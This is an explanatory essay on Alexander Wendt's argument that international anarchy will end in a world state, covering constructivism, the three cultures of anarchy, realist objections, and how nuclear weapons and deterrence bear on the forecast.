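# Alexander Wendt's Argument That International Anarchy Leads to a World State

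## Anarchy, balancing and the forecast of a world state

Alexander Wendt, a political scientist at The Ohio State University, argues that the system of sovereign states will end in a world state. He made the argument in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. Few other scholars of international relations make so strong a claim. Realists expect conflict between states to continue indefinitely. Liberals think that institutions, trade and democracy can bring peace among separate states for as long as those conditions last. Like both camps, Wendt starts from anarchy, the absence of a government above states, but he argues that anarchy will eventually produce such a government.

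Scholars use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them, not disorder. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and may live in peace for generations. The counterpart of anarchy is sovereignty, commonly defined as supreme legal authority over a territory and its people. Wendt defines sovereignty more narrowly, as the exclusive right to enforce the law of the land, because his subject is organised violence. He takes a test for it from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that the sovereign is whoever can decide, without answering to anyone, that certain people stand outside the community and may be killed if necessary. By that test there are about 190 sovereigns in the world, and each judges for itself which foreigners threaten it.

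### Why Waltz expects anarchy to last

Wendt wants to overturn neorealism, the theory Kenneth Waltz founded with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Its few premises, as John Mearsheimer restates them in *Reckless States and Realism*, are that states are the key actors in a system with no higher authority and that their primary motive is to survive. This leads to self-help, in which each state takes sole responsibility for its own security because it has nobody else to call on. When one power grows strong enough to dominate, the others balance against it by arming or forming alliances. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Waltz's book contrast balancing with "bandwagoning", or siding with the stronger party. A balance of power can appear without any state intending it. On Wendt's reading of Waltz, states that fail to balance under anarchy disappear over time, leaving only those that do. Successful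 balancing also keeps any one state from absorbing the rest, so anarchy reproduces itself, along with the pressure to balance.

Waltz held to this view after the Cold War, when many scholars thought events had proved him wrong. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* he answered critics who believed that changed conditions had made anarchy, self-help and balancing obsolete. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* summarises his main reply, which is that states have no one above them to enforce promises and so cannot be sure that a present friend will stay friendly, even in a world made up entirely of democracies. Waltz did not regret that his theory left no room for a world government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *World Government* (2006, substantively revised January 2021), he thought such a government would pursue its own organisational interests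 at the expense of states' interests and freedom.

### Constructivism and Wendt's four texts

Wendt first challenged the claim that anarchy by itself produces self-help. In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), he accepted Waltz's description of the contemporary world as a competitive, self-help system but disputed the explanation. He argued that anarchy and the distribution of military power are not enough to predict whether two states will be friends or foes, or whether they will respect each other's sovereignty. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are weak neighbours of the United States. Wendt attributed the difference to what states have come to expect of one another through their past dealings. On this account, self-help is an institution that states created and could undo.

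That position belongs to constructivism, the view that shared ideas and interaction create states' identities and interests. Nicholas Onuf had introduced the term to the field only in 1989. Wendt and Martha Finnemore, another early constructivist, look back on the movement in *When “Old” Constructivism Was New* (Finnemore and Wendt, 2024). They repeat its best-known illustration, that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones do. They also report surveys of more than a thousand international relations scholars, in which the share who chose constructivism as the best description of their approach rose from 15% in 2004 to 25% in 2017. Wendt was therefore no outsider when he made his forecast. But constructivism's popularity is not evidence for the forecast, and a constructivist can accept everything in the 1992 article and still think the future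 is open.

The second text is a book, *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), in which Wendt distinguished three cultures of anarchy according to whether states expect one another to act as enemies, rivals or friends. The third, the 2003 article, seems to contradict the first, because if anarchy is what states make of it, it should not lead to any particular outcome. Wendt responds that states still choose what they do at any given moment and can take many paths, but he thinks the structure of the system makes all those paths end in a world state.

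The fourth text is the transcript of a talk that Wendt gave at Hiram College in Ohio on 28 February 2014, which Baylor University billed as a debate with the political theorist Timothy Burns. The transcript appeared online in July 2015 as *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*. Wendt told the audience that he had meant to turn the 2003 article into a book quickly, but had spent the intervening years on a project about quantum theory and social science. He still thought a world state was inevitable, but his explanation had changed. In 2003 he had tried to show that a world state would come whether or not anyone liked it. He now thought that its moral desirability was part of the reason it would come, because liberal democracies would find it increasingly hard to defend a right to kill foreigners without answering to them.

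What follows is still based on the 2003 article. In it, Wendt defends both the forecast and the kind of explanation behind it, which explains a process by the end it moves towards. He admits in the opening pages that where space was short he gave priority to defending this form of explanation and left the theory of world state formation "at the level of a sketch".

### The argument in brief

Wendt argues that states under anarchy cannot count on others for protection, so they compete in arms, which makes weapons and wars more destructive over time. People and groups also want recognition, meaning acceptance by others as subjects with standing, and will struggle for it if they do not get it. Anarchy allows them to use force in that struggle, but the growing destructiveness of force makes this less and less tolerable. States that cannot win recognition by conquest without unbearable losses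 come to grant it to one another, and slowly acquire a collective identity in which each counts the others' fate as its own. The system passes through five stages, each a response to the instability of the one before. It becomes stable only as a world state, because only a world state can enforce the recognition of people and groups.

Wendt's argument depends on both the arms competition and the desire for recognition. Neorealists already accept the first and conclude from it that anarchy will continue, but in Wendt's view they leave out the second. Waltz supposes that people want physical security above all else, while Wendt ranks recognition beside it. If the desire for recognition turned out to be weak, or if states could easily satisfy it while keeping their sovereignty, Wendt would lose his reason for expecting the system to move past a stable balance of power.

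Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years. He put a question mark after the figure and added that his argument does not depend on it. He repeated the range and the disclaimer in the Hiram talk more than ten years later. His theory therefore predicts the direction of change but not its timing. Wendt calls the world state an end-state, a condition that a system tends to reach and then maintains. He allows for long delays and steps backwards on the way there, so 200 years without a world state would prove his guess wrong but would not count against the theory.

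### What would count as a world state

Wendt takes his definition of a state from the German sociologist Max Weber, for whom it is an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. A world state is the same thing on a global scale. Wendt finds four elements in this definition. There must be a common power, so that those who control armed force cannot make decisions about it independently. The people subject to that power must see it as rightful, which rules out a gang that holds a territory by terror alone. The organisation must be sovereign, in the sense already given. And it must be able to act as a single agent, which Wendt thinks requires its members to see themselves as a "we" to which they will subordinate their private judgment.

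Weber's definition of a state does not require it to treat its members as equals. A monarchy or dictatorship can meet the definition if its subjects accept the regime as legitimate, so a conqueror of the whole world might also meet it for a time. Wendt calls world rule that does not recognise its subjects as equals an empire, and he expects an empire to break up. The world state he forecasts meets Weber's definition and also recognises everyone in it as an equal.

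Three things would have to change before the present system met this standard:

- **A universal security community.** States would no longer routinely see each other as physical threats and would expect to settle their disputes peacefully. An occasional aggressor might still appear, much as crime persists inside states, but the general security dilemma, in which one state's defensive arming frightens others into arming too, would be gone.
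- **Universal collective security.** If an aggressor did appear, all the others would treat the attack on one as an attack on all.
- **Universal supranational authority.** There would be a procedure for making binding and legitimate decisions about the use of this joint force, and states would surrender their sovereignty over security to it.

The first two changes would produce the common power but leave the world in anarchy, because each state could still refuse to take part. The third would remove the right to refuse. Cooperation would become compulsory and enforceable, as it is for citizens within a country, and today's states would become local branches of a larger one.

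Wendt argues that a world state would not need a single army under the United Nations, since national armies could carry out enforcement on its behalf, somewhat as NATO members do. It would also not need one leader with the last word, provided that some process of deliberation could reach binding decisions. Culture, economic policy and most of politics could remain local. His model is the European Union, which would become a world state if it completed its integration and then spread over the globe. In the Hiram talk, he compared the remaining national forces to the police and National Guard units of the American states. He also conceded that control over armed force is the part of sovereignty that EU members have been least willing to hand over.

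These allowances make the idea less alarming, but they also make a world state harder to distinguish from a strong system of collective security. In both, national armies might be stationed in the same places and answer the same calls for help. The difference would show only when a powerful member refused an order or tried to leave and rearm. Wendt chose the strict definition for this reason. He thinks looser arrangements fail because of "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers", and he expects the system to stay unstable until someone can hold great powers to account. He also regards the definition as a deliberately hard case, since a weaker one might let him call the United Nations a world state already, a claim that would be easy to defend but not very interesting.

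Unlike Wendt, Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel did not forecast a world state. Kant expected a peaceful federation of republics that keep their sovereignty, partly because he feared that a single world government would become despotic. Hegel, from whom Wendt takes the idea of a struggle for recognition, expected a world of self-sufficient nation-states in which war remains legitimate.

### World government in current scholarship

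Wendt's article came early in a revival of academic interest in world government. The previous wave followed the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when Albert Einstein and other prominent figures in the United States called for a world state as the only way to prevent a third world war. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, dates the end of that campaign to the failure in late 1946 of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic weapons. By the 1950s serious discussion had largely stopped. Around 1960 the realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but even they could not say how the United States and the Soviet Union would ever agree to one.

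Interest in a world state returned after the Cold War. The 2008 essay reported that the idea was re-entering the mainstream, and named Wendt and the political scientist Daniel Deudney as its leading theorists. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether a world state would be desirable or attainable, but by then the questions had begun to change. Albert, Harste and colleagues (2012), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, picked out the newer questions of whether elements of a world state already exist, whether one is inevitable, and whether it would last. They think world statehood is emerging now, in human rights law and in institutions that make collective decisions above the level of the nation-state. But they mean something different from Wendt by statehood. The statehood they describe consists of overlapping authorities and needs no final arbiter when rules conflict,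 so by Wendt's criterion it is still anarchy.

Wendt's conclusion remains uncommon despite the revival. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets out his argument at length and presents him as an exception in a field where many theorists seem to reject world government as infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. It also notes that practical arguments for a world state in Weber's sense "have gained traction again" among realists, with examples from 2010 to 2019. Those are arguments that the world needs such a state, which is a weaker claim than Wendt's prediction that one will form.

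Deudney's position matters most here because Wendt takes much of the material half of his argument from him, including the point that modern weapons have left states as exposed to sudden death as individuals are without a government. Deudney accepts this danger but never thought a world state inevitable. In work from 2019 and 2020 he went further, and according to the same entry he now considers a top-down world state impractical and conceptually dead. He proposes instead a republican federal order, in which states bind one another through mutual restraints without a hierarchy above them.

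## How interaction makes states enemies, rivals or friends

Wendt's forecast of a world state depends on his 1992 claim that anarchy is what states make of it. If anarchy by itself kept states suspicious, they could never come to see each other's fate as their own, and they would never give up control of their armies.

### Self-help as an institution

Waltz defined the structure of a political system by its ordering principle, whether its units perform different functions, and the distribution of power among them. The ordering principle of world politics is anarchy and all states perform much the same functions, so in practice only the distribution of power varies. Wendt thought these three elements were not enough to predict how two states will treat each other, so he added a fourth, states' collective understanding of themselves and each other.

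Wendt calls any relatively stable set of identities and interests an institution, so self-help is one. Two enemies who know exactly what to expect of each other share an institution as much as two allies do. A single state cannot end self-help on its own, because it has to deal with what all the other states expect. But self-help lasts only as long as states keep acting on it.

Wendt describes three security systems that can exist under anarchy. In a competitive system, each state sees another's gain as its own loss and infers other states' intentions from their weapons. In an individualistic system, states are indifferent to each other's security and care only about their own gains, so they can cooperate, though each is tempted to rely on others' efforts instead of contributing. In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all. Wendt counts the first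 two as self-help systems because each state in them regards its security as its own affair.

Wendt's account of what causes self-help starts from a distinction in Waltz's earlier book, *Man, the State, and War* (1959). Waltz wrote that wars occur "because there is nothing to prevent them". This makes anarchy a permissive cause, which allows wars, but something else, such as an ambitious ruler, has to start them. Wendt accuses Waltz of sliding from this to the stronger claim that war may break out at any moment. By 1979 Waltz had also dropped rulers and domestic politics from his theory, leaving anarchy as the only cause of self-help. Wendt kept the permissive reading, so he had to explain what else produces self-help.

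### The first meeting of ego and alter

Wendt's answer is a story about two actors, "ego" and "alter", who meet for the first time. It rests on an idea from sociology, that people form a picture of themselves from the way others treat them. Each actor has a government, some material power and a wish to survive. Wendt stipulates that neither has an inborn or domestic urge to conquer and that they have no history with each other. Their relationship then develops as follows:

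1. Ego makes a gesture. It might advance, retreat, brandish its weapons, lay them down or attack.
2. Alter interprets the gesture. It cannot see ego's intentions, so it goes by what it can observe, such as numbers, direction of movement and immediate consequences, and by what it would mean itself if it acted that way.
3. Alter responds, and ego interprets the response. Each now has a tentative expectation of the other.
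4. The exchange repeats. Experience rewards some expectations and discourages others, until both have settled views of who they are to each other and define their interests accordingly.

If each side keeps doing things the other finds threatening, both learn to distrust each other and to think of security in selfish terms. This creates a security dilemma that did not exist at the start. If each side instead shows regard for the other's safety, they can come to identify with each other.

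A realist would advise alter to assume the worst from the start, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that fatal mistakes are possible inside a country too, and that society could not exist if people acted only on the worst possibility. They act on probabilities, which they learn from what others do. He asks how people would react to visitors from another planet. If a thousand spaceships arrived and destroyed New York, people would fight. If one ship arrived with what seemed to be a message of peace, they would stay alert but probably respond in kind, if only to avoid making an enemy of a dangerous stranger. The example shows that people don't automatically assume the worst, but not that trust would be safe, since hostile visitors could also send one ship and a friendly message.

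Other critics doubt that strangers ever meet on such neutral terms. E-IR's *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, a student essay, relays Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney's 1995 objection that cultures come to a first meeting with images of themselves and of outsiders already drawn from myths, texts and traditions. European colonisers, for instance, regarded the peoples they conquered as inferior. On this view, ideas formed at home partly decide how a first encounter goes.

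By 1999 Wendt had himself given up much of the neutral starting point. The political scientist Dale Copeland traces the change in a 2000 review essay, reprinted in *Constructivism and International Relations* (Guzzini and Leander, 2005). Wendt now held that states need survival, autonomy, economic well-being and collective self-esteem even before they interact. He also accepted findings from social psychology that members of a group almost always favour one another over outsiders, which makes selfish behaviour likely in early encounters. In Suganami's summary of this view (*On Wendt's philosophy*, 2002), aggressive and selfish states prosper at the expense of others when a system first forms, hostility spreads by imitation, and enmity comes to seem a property of the system itself. Realists would expect something similar, but Wendt thinks that states can later unlearn their initial selfishness.

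### One predator among many

Realists have a simple argument for why states cannot unlearn power politics. Suppose that one state, for whatever reason, becomes aggressive. Its neighbours must arm or risk destruction, because nobody else will protect them. A single predator therefore forces every state into power politics, even if most are peaceful. Wendt calls this argument "straightforward and compelling" and recognises that it is strong because it assumes so little.

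Wendt concedes that in a world of two states, if one is a predator, the other must look after itself or suffer the consequences. In a world of many states, he argues, the effect depends on when the predator appears. If it appears when states already deeply distrust one another, they will struggle to form an alliance and will probably fall out once the danger has passed. If it appears after they have come to identify with one another, they will all defend the victim, even those the predator does not threaten. Wendt accepts that balance-of-power politics will return if the predator is too strong for all of them together.

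For Wendt, what other states can do about an aggressor also depends on why it is aggressive. If the aggression comes purely from human nature or domestic politics, they must keep competing until they destroy the aggressor or it changes from within. If it comes partly from how others treated that state in the past, they may be able to change it by treating it differently. Wendt mentions Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as possible examples of the second kind, and lists appeasement among the remedies. Nazi Germany is an awkward example because Britain and France tried to appease it in 1938 and failed.

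This answer explains how a community of states could survive a predator, but not how one could form while predators are still around, which Wendt admits is hard. Self-help systems reward competition and punish generosity, so states that behave differently may not last. Governments also cling to familiar roles to avoid uncertainty and because of their commitments to allies and their own citizens. Wendt notes that a realist could therefore accept that states created self-help and still argue that they can hardly ever escape it.

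His main evidence that they can escape is sovereignty. States that once recognised no right to territory came to respect one another's borders. Wendt thinks this requires frequent contact and dissatisfaction with the status quo, but not much trust, because each state need only recognise the others for as long as they recognise it. The Bahamas could not stop the United States from conquering it, nor could Togo stop Nigeria or Vanuatu stop Australia, and he judges that any sanctions would do the stronger states very little harm. In his view, they have no interest in conquest because they accept their neighbours' right to exist. Western states did not extend that recognition to Native American and African peoples, whom they conquered, enslaved and killed in large numbers.

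### Three cultures of anarchy

Seven years later, in *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt replaced the three security systems with three cultures of anarchy, which are sets of ideas that states share, each centred on one role. In a Hobbesian culture, states see one another as enemies who will observe no limit on violence. In a Lockean culture, they are rivals, who may fight over their interests but do not try to eliminate each other. In a Kantian culture, they are friends, who settle disputes without force and stand together against outside threats. By Wendt's rough dating, as Copeland reports it, international politics was Hobbesian until the seventeenth century and has been Lockean since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, with a Kantian culture emerging only recently and among democracies.

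Each culture can take hold to three degrees, depending on why states comply with it. They may comply because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think it legitimate. For example, the United States might refrain from conquering the Bahamas only because another power would stop it (the first degree), because it would lose more than it gained (the second), or because it thinks conquest wrong and does not consider it (the third). Wendt associates these explanations respectively with neorealism, neoliberalism (the theory that international institutions help self-interested states to cooperate) and his own approach. At the first two degrees, a culture affects only how states behave and what they believe about their surroundings. At the third, it also shapes what they want.

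States can internalize each of the three cultures to three degrees, which makes nine combinations. Wendt complains that most scholars consider only some of them, because they assume that more shared ideas mean more cooperation. States can share the belief that war is glorious and hold it as deeply as any belief in peace. They can also keep the peace without believing in it, because a stronger power enforces it or because war would not benefit them. The amount of conflict in the world therefore does not show whether ideas or material forces are producing it.

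Wendt argues that the more deeply states have absorbed a culture, the harder it is to change, so a constructivist should expect slower change than a realist does. This raises a difficulty for his forecast of a world state. If states now respect sovereignty because they think it legitimate, they have absorbed the Lockean culture to the third degree, and a world state would require them to give up a right they sincerely value. In 1999 Wendt did not claim that they would. He thought a move backwards was unlikely, but a move towards a Kantian culture was not guaranteed.

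### What moves a system towards friendship

Wendt's 1999 book names four factors that could turn rivals into friends. Suganami gives a compact account of them.

The first is interdependence, which means that what happens to each state depends on what the others choose. It can prompt governments to ask what "we" should do, especially if somebody persuades them to see their situation that way. Common fate, in which a danger threatens states as a group, has a similar effect, although political leaders or networks of experts may have to work hard to make people notice the danger if it is not acute. Homogeneity, or likeness between states, makes it easier for them to see one another as members of the same group, but Wendt does not think it can produce cooperation by itself.

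The fourth factor, self-restraint, differs from the others in that it addresses states' fear of exploitation. States with that fear will hold back however good their reasons for cooperating, so they need grounds to believe that others will restrain themselves. Wendt suggests three ways they could come to believe this. States may watch one another settle disputes peacefully for so long that they come to expect it. Democracies may recognise in each other a strong domestic habit of peaceful settlement. Or a state may realise that its own conduct causes part of the hostility it faces, and bind itself or make a sacrifice without waiting for the others, as the Soviet Union did under Mikhail Gorbachev.

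Suganami finds these hypotheses plausible enough to deserve historical case studies, but stresses that Wendt offers them as possible paths and does not use them to explain any actual transition. He also notes that Wendt almost entirely leaves out states' cultural differences and unequal power. Inequality matters a great deal for a world state because a weak country has much to gain from a promise of mutual protection, while a great power may conclude that it can protect itself.

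### An illustration with numbers

Repeated interaction might change how far states trust each other and how much they care about each other. A simple game called the stag hunt can separate these two effects. It is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch a hare alone. In the game, two states each choose whether to cooperate or to arm. If both cooperate, each gets 4. A state that arms gets 3 whatever the other does, and a state that cooperates while the other arms gets 0. These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Wendt.

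Suppose each state adds to its own payoff *w* times the other's payoff. A state with *w* = 0 is indifferent to its neighbour, one with a positive *w* values its neighbour's welfare, and one with a negative *w* resents its neighbour's gains. Wendt remarks in a footnote that rational choice theorists might describe his idea of identification in roughly this way, as "interdependent utilities".

Let *p* be the probability, in one state's judgment, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth *p*(4 + 4*w*) + (1 − *p*)(3*w*), and arming is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(3 + 3*w*). The first is larger when

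*p* > 3 / (4 + 4*w*).

An indifferent state therefore cooperates only if it is more than 75% sure that its neighbour will too. The threshold is 50% at *w* = 0.5 and 100% at *w* = −0.25. At lower values of *w*, cooperation is never the better choice, because the state dislikes its neighbour's gain more than it likes its own extra point.

Much also depends on how badly a state suffers if it cooperates alone. If the loss is a conquest worth −6 instead of a disappointment worth 0, the condition becomes *p* > 9 / (10 + 4*w*), and most of the thresholds rise:

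| Weight on the other's payoff (*w*) | Trust needed if a lone cooperator gets 0 | Trust needed if a lone cooperator gets −6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 38% | 64% |

Many non-constructivist theorists accept that interaction can raise *p*. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that selfish players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each copies the other's last move. Axelrod's players remain selfish, so they go back to defecting when that benefits them more. Wendt's distinctive claim is that interaction also changes *w*. Of his four factors, self-restraint mainly raises *p*, while the other three give states reasons to raise *w*. If he is right, states with a long record of cooperation should tolerate more doubt about each other than newly acquainted states with the same weapons.

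Wendt denies that anarchy alone puts states in a stag hunt, since the payoffs already assume that states have learned to see their interests as separate. He would object to treating this game as the starting point of world politics, because it applies to states that already have some history.

### Mearsheimer's objections

Mearsheimer attacked constructivism and related theories in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1994/95. Wendt called the article the most systematic neorealist response so far, although he thought it full of misunderstandings. Mearsheimer's main complaint was that these theorists do not explain why some ideas about world politics prevail and others fail. When they try, he argued, they fall back on material causes such as nuclear weapons or economic change, as a realist would. He added that even if power politics is only a habit of thought, it has lasted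 for many centuries. He cited Markus Fischer's study of Europe between 800 and 1300, when people professed an ideal of Christian unity but in practice fought for territory, formed alliances and balanced against power.

In *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) replied that he shared Mearsheimer's basic assumptions, including that states want to survive and can never be completely certain of one another's intentions, but he denied that war follows from them. He wrote that he could not be certain of walking safely to class either, but that "possibility is not probability". In his view, material balancing does not plausibly explain the peace between Norway and Sweden or between Nigeria and Benin. He added that a long record of war and power politics does not show that realism explains them correctly, because shared ideas can produce war as well as peace.

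The last point is sound, but it also means that peace is not evidence for constructivism, just as war is not evidence against it. Wendt and Finnemore accept something like this in *When “Old” Constructivism Was New*, where they describe constructivism as a social theory and not a theory of politics. Like rational choice theory, it predicts nothing until someone specifies the actors and their circumstances. The 1992 argument can therefore show that states could become friends, but showing that they will requires another theory. The four factors partly meet Mearsheimer's demand for a mechanism. The 2003 article adds the growing destructiveness of weapons, a material cause of the kind Mearsheimer thought constructivists needed.

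Mearsheimer and Wendt also disagreed about the end of the Cold War. Mearsheimer thought realism could explain why Gorbachev gave up the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, since the Soviet economy could no longer support it and nuclear weapons offered a cheap defence. Wendt agreed that the weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety, but argued that another leader might have responded to decline with aggression. In Wendt's view, Gorbachev saw that Soviet conduct was helping to keep the conflict going and chose to change that conduct. Both explanations came after the event, and Finnemore and Wendt recall that the end of the Cold War surprised everyone in the field, including the future constructivists.

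### Copeland on uncertainty

Copeland argues that two states that want only security may still fight if neither can tell that the other wants the same. In the stag hunt, two indifferent states that are each 70% sure the other will cooperate will both arm, although neither wishes the other any harm. Wendt's point that possibility is not probability does not remove this danger, because when a mistake means conquest, as in the right-hand column of the table, an indifferent state will arm even if it thinks the chance of betrayal is only 15%. Wendt's comparison with the walk to class also leaves out the police, who make the walk safer and have no counterpart under anarchy.

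Copeland adds that states have reasons to deceive. A government that plans to attack later will behave well in the meantime, so good behaviour proves little. The problem is worst where states comply with a culture only because they are forced to or because it serves their interests, since their private motives then differ from their conduct. Wendt's best answer is that a state can reveal something about its present aims by making a sacrifice that an aggressor would be reluctant to copy, such as withdrawing troops or giving up territory.

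States can learn much less about each other's future aims from interaction than about their present ones. A state that sincerely wants peace today may change its mind after a revolution, an election or an economic collapse, and its neighbours cannot rule this out through diplomacy. Wendt set domestic politics aside to study how states shape one another. Copeland notes the irony that constructivists who study domestic politics stress how changeable states are, which gives prudent leaders a reason to watch the balance of power even among friends. Russia fits his argument. Gorbachev's restraint was real, but he lost office in 1991, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

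Copeland concludes that Wendt has offered too little historical evidence to settle the matter against realism. The hardest objection for Wendt to meet is still that states cannot be sure of each other's future intentions. His 2003 argument relies on a similar uncertainty, since he expects the danger from rogue great powers to push states towards a common authority. But the same danger could stop them from creating one, because leaders who cannot rely on their friends' future intentions have reason both to want an enforcer and to avoid being the first to give up their own forces.

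## How military competition raises the cost of war and the size of states

In the material half of Wendt's 2003 argument, the security dilemma eventually creates pressure for larger political units. Wendt notes that states in an arms race compete over the quality of weapons as well as the quantity, because a technological lead may win a war. Not every state will seek a lead, but when some gain one, the others must copy it or risk defeat. Once they have copied it, the advantage is gone, but every state needs better technology than before to be secure. In the Hiram talk, Wendt compared this to a ratchet. Better military technology usually means more destructive weapons, so each round raises the cost of war between equals.

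The hydrogen bomb is an example of this. In 1952 the United States tested a thermonuclear device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a similar design three years later. Neither country had gained a lasting lead, and both were now exposed to far worse destruction.

In the last step of the argument, more destructive weapons lead to larger political units. If weapons reach further and destroy more, a small territory no longer protects the people in it, and organising security over a wider area becomes more efficient. States of equal strength may do this by agreement, while a stronger state may do it by conquest, as European states did with gunpowder and artillery, first at home and then in their colonies. In both cases, Wendt sees "upward pressure on the optimal scale of states".

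### Herz and the hard shell of the state

The idea that weapons determine the size of states is older than Wendt's article. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, the realist John Herz (1957), best known for the concept of the security dilemma, wrote that the meaning and function of the sovereign state had become doubtful. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, explains that Herz thought sovereignty rested physically on military control of a territory with a "hard shell" that kept attackers out, so a state had to be big enough to defend itself. The League of Nations applied a version of this test when it refused to admit Liechtenstein, but the United Nations has paid it hardly any attention.

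Herz thought that blockades, propaganda and bombers had already weakened the state's defensive shell before 1945, and that nuclear weapons bypassed it. In the notes to his 1957 article, he quotes Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon rise over Paris in 1783 and imagined ten thousand soldiers descending from the clouds. Franklin hoped that being unable to guard against such an attack might convince rulers of the folly of war, but they kept fighting wars even after attacks from the air began.

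Wendt treats Herz as the one realist who clearly argued that the state would eventually be superseded, but Herz took back some of his earlier ideas in *The Territorial State Revisited* (Herz, 1968). Stirk reports that Herz called his earlier essay somewhat rash and pointed to signs of a "new territoriality", such as the declining importance of foreign bases once the superpowers had intercontinental missiles. Herz was not confident that it would last, but he feared "genuine, raw chaos" would follow rather than a government above states. He therefore explains why states might fail to protect their people but gives no reason to expect something larger to replace them.

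### Nuclear one-worldism

Deudney turned Herz's insight into a general theory, which he calls nuclear one-worldism. It holds that nuclear weapons have changed the human situation so much that survival requires an equally large change in political order. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney 2024) contrasts this theory with two other schools. One regards nuclear weapons as another step in a long series of military inventions. The other wants to use deterrence, supported by arms control, to make anarchy safer without ending it.

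The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals need a government because even the weakest person can kill the strongest. He did not extend this argument to states, since they are much harder to kill. Wendt responds that nuclear missiles remove that difference, because an aggressor can now destroy a state in one blow. Realists often compare states to billiard balls, which survive collisions, and Wendt borrows Deudney's image of nuclear weapons turning them into eggs.

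In the 1940s and 1950s almost all nuclear one-worlders wanted a world state, but they feared it might become a despotism, and none of the checks they devised seemed reliable. Deudney therefore proposes that states dismantle their deployed nuclear weapons, monitor one another, and keep hardened sites from which they could slowly rebuild an arsenal. States would also keep the right to withdraw, which Wendt's strict definition of a world state rules out.

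Wendt and Deudney also differ over where destructive technology comes from. In the work that Wendt drew on, Deudney treated it as an outside shock to the system of states, and so he called political integration probable but not inevitable. Wendt replies that anarchy also produces such technology, because insecure states pay for better weapons. If he is right, the pressure to form larger units will last as long as anarchy does, rather than depending on outside advances that might stop.

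The Cold War supports Wendt on this point. Deudney himself now writes that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a series of major military advances. But he also credits modern science and industry in general. Competition between states cannot change what is physically possible. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938 without looking for a weapon. Military rivalry explains why governments turned the discovery into bombs within seven years, but not why a small mass of uranium can destroy a city. Anarchy gives states a constant reason to look for more destructive weapons, but it does not guarantee that they will find them or that the next important invention will favour large states.

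### Why states may prefer a nuclear stand-off

*Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, examines the attempt to apply Hobbes to nuclear-armed states. Wendt accepts two of Kavka's objections and concludes that the material argument alone is not enough to show that a world state will form.

One of them concerns mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A person in Hobbes's state of nature can kill a sleeping neighbour and live, but a nuclear aggressor cannot expect to survive the victim's retaliation. This should deter states that are not suicidal, and they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as both superpowers did in the Cold War.

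A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance of nuclear war in a given year, *L* the loss if it happens, and *c* the yearly cost that a state attaches to living under a world government. If such a government would remove the danger completely, the state still prefers anarchy as long as

*pL* < *c*.

Military competition raises the cost of war, but mutual deterrence lowers its probability. If the probability falls faster than the cost rises, more destructive weapons make anarchy easier to tolerate. The process Wendt describes would then make a world state less likely.

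There are good reasons to doubt that *p* is reliably low. Herz pointed out in the 1957 article that even if both sides want to act rationally, neither can be sure that the other will. Each must then consider what the other believes about it, what the other thinks it believes, and so on without end. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence takes "sustained intelligent effort" and does not follow automatically from having nuclear weapons. Deudney says that evidence released since the Cold War shows the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people had thought. He also cites accidents with the weapons and their control systems.

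A small yearly risk of nuclear war also adds up. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes the novelist Martin Amis's complaint that deterrence would have to last until "the death of the sun". If *p* stayed constant at 0.5%, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 39% over one century and 63% over two, the period in which Wendt guesses a world state will form. At 0.1% a year, it would be 10% and 18%. Nobody knows the true value, and these rates are only examples, but they show how a government that looks a few years ahead could reasonably accept a risk that would be alarming over two centuries.

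So deterrence may well fail eventually, but that is not enough to support the material argument. Wendt's argument also requires governments to act on the danger before a catastrophic war, or to learn from a war that enough of them survive. Deudney is less hopeful, since a thermonuclear war might end the movement toward a world state instead of speeding it up.

### What the record of war shows

The ratchet implies that war could be worse than before, but actual wars may not be, because states may avoid those that have become too damaging. Wendt thinks they have done so. In the Hiram talk, he said that major war between states was now almost impossible, because nuclear war would be national suicide and because economies depend so heavily on one another.

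The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war was in decline. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested this claim against two centuries of data in *Only the Dead* (2019). The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), an article about the book, reports that he found no long-term fall in the frequency or deadliness of war, although states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended. The comparative peace since 1945 could be due to chance. Braumoeller estimated that if the world keeps fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, which would mean at least 70 million dead.

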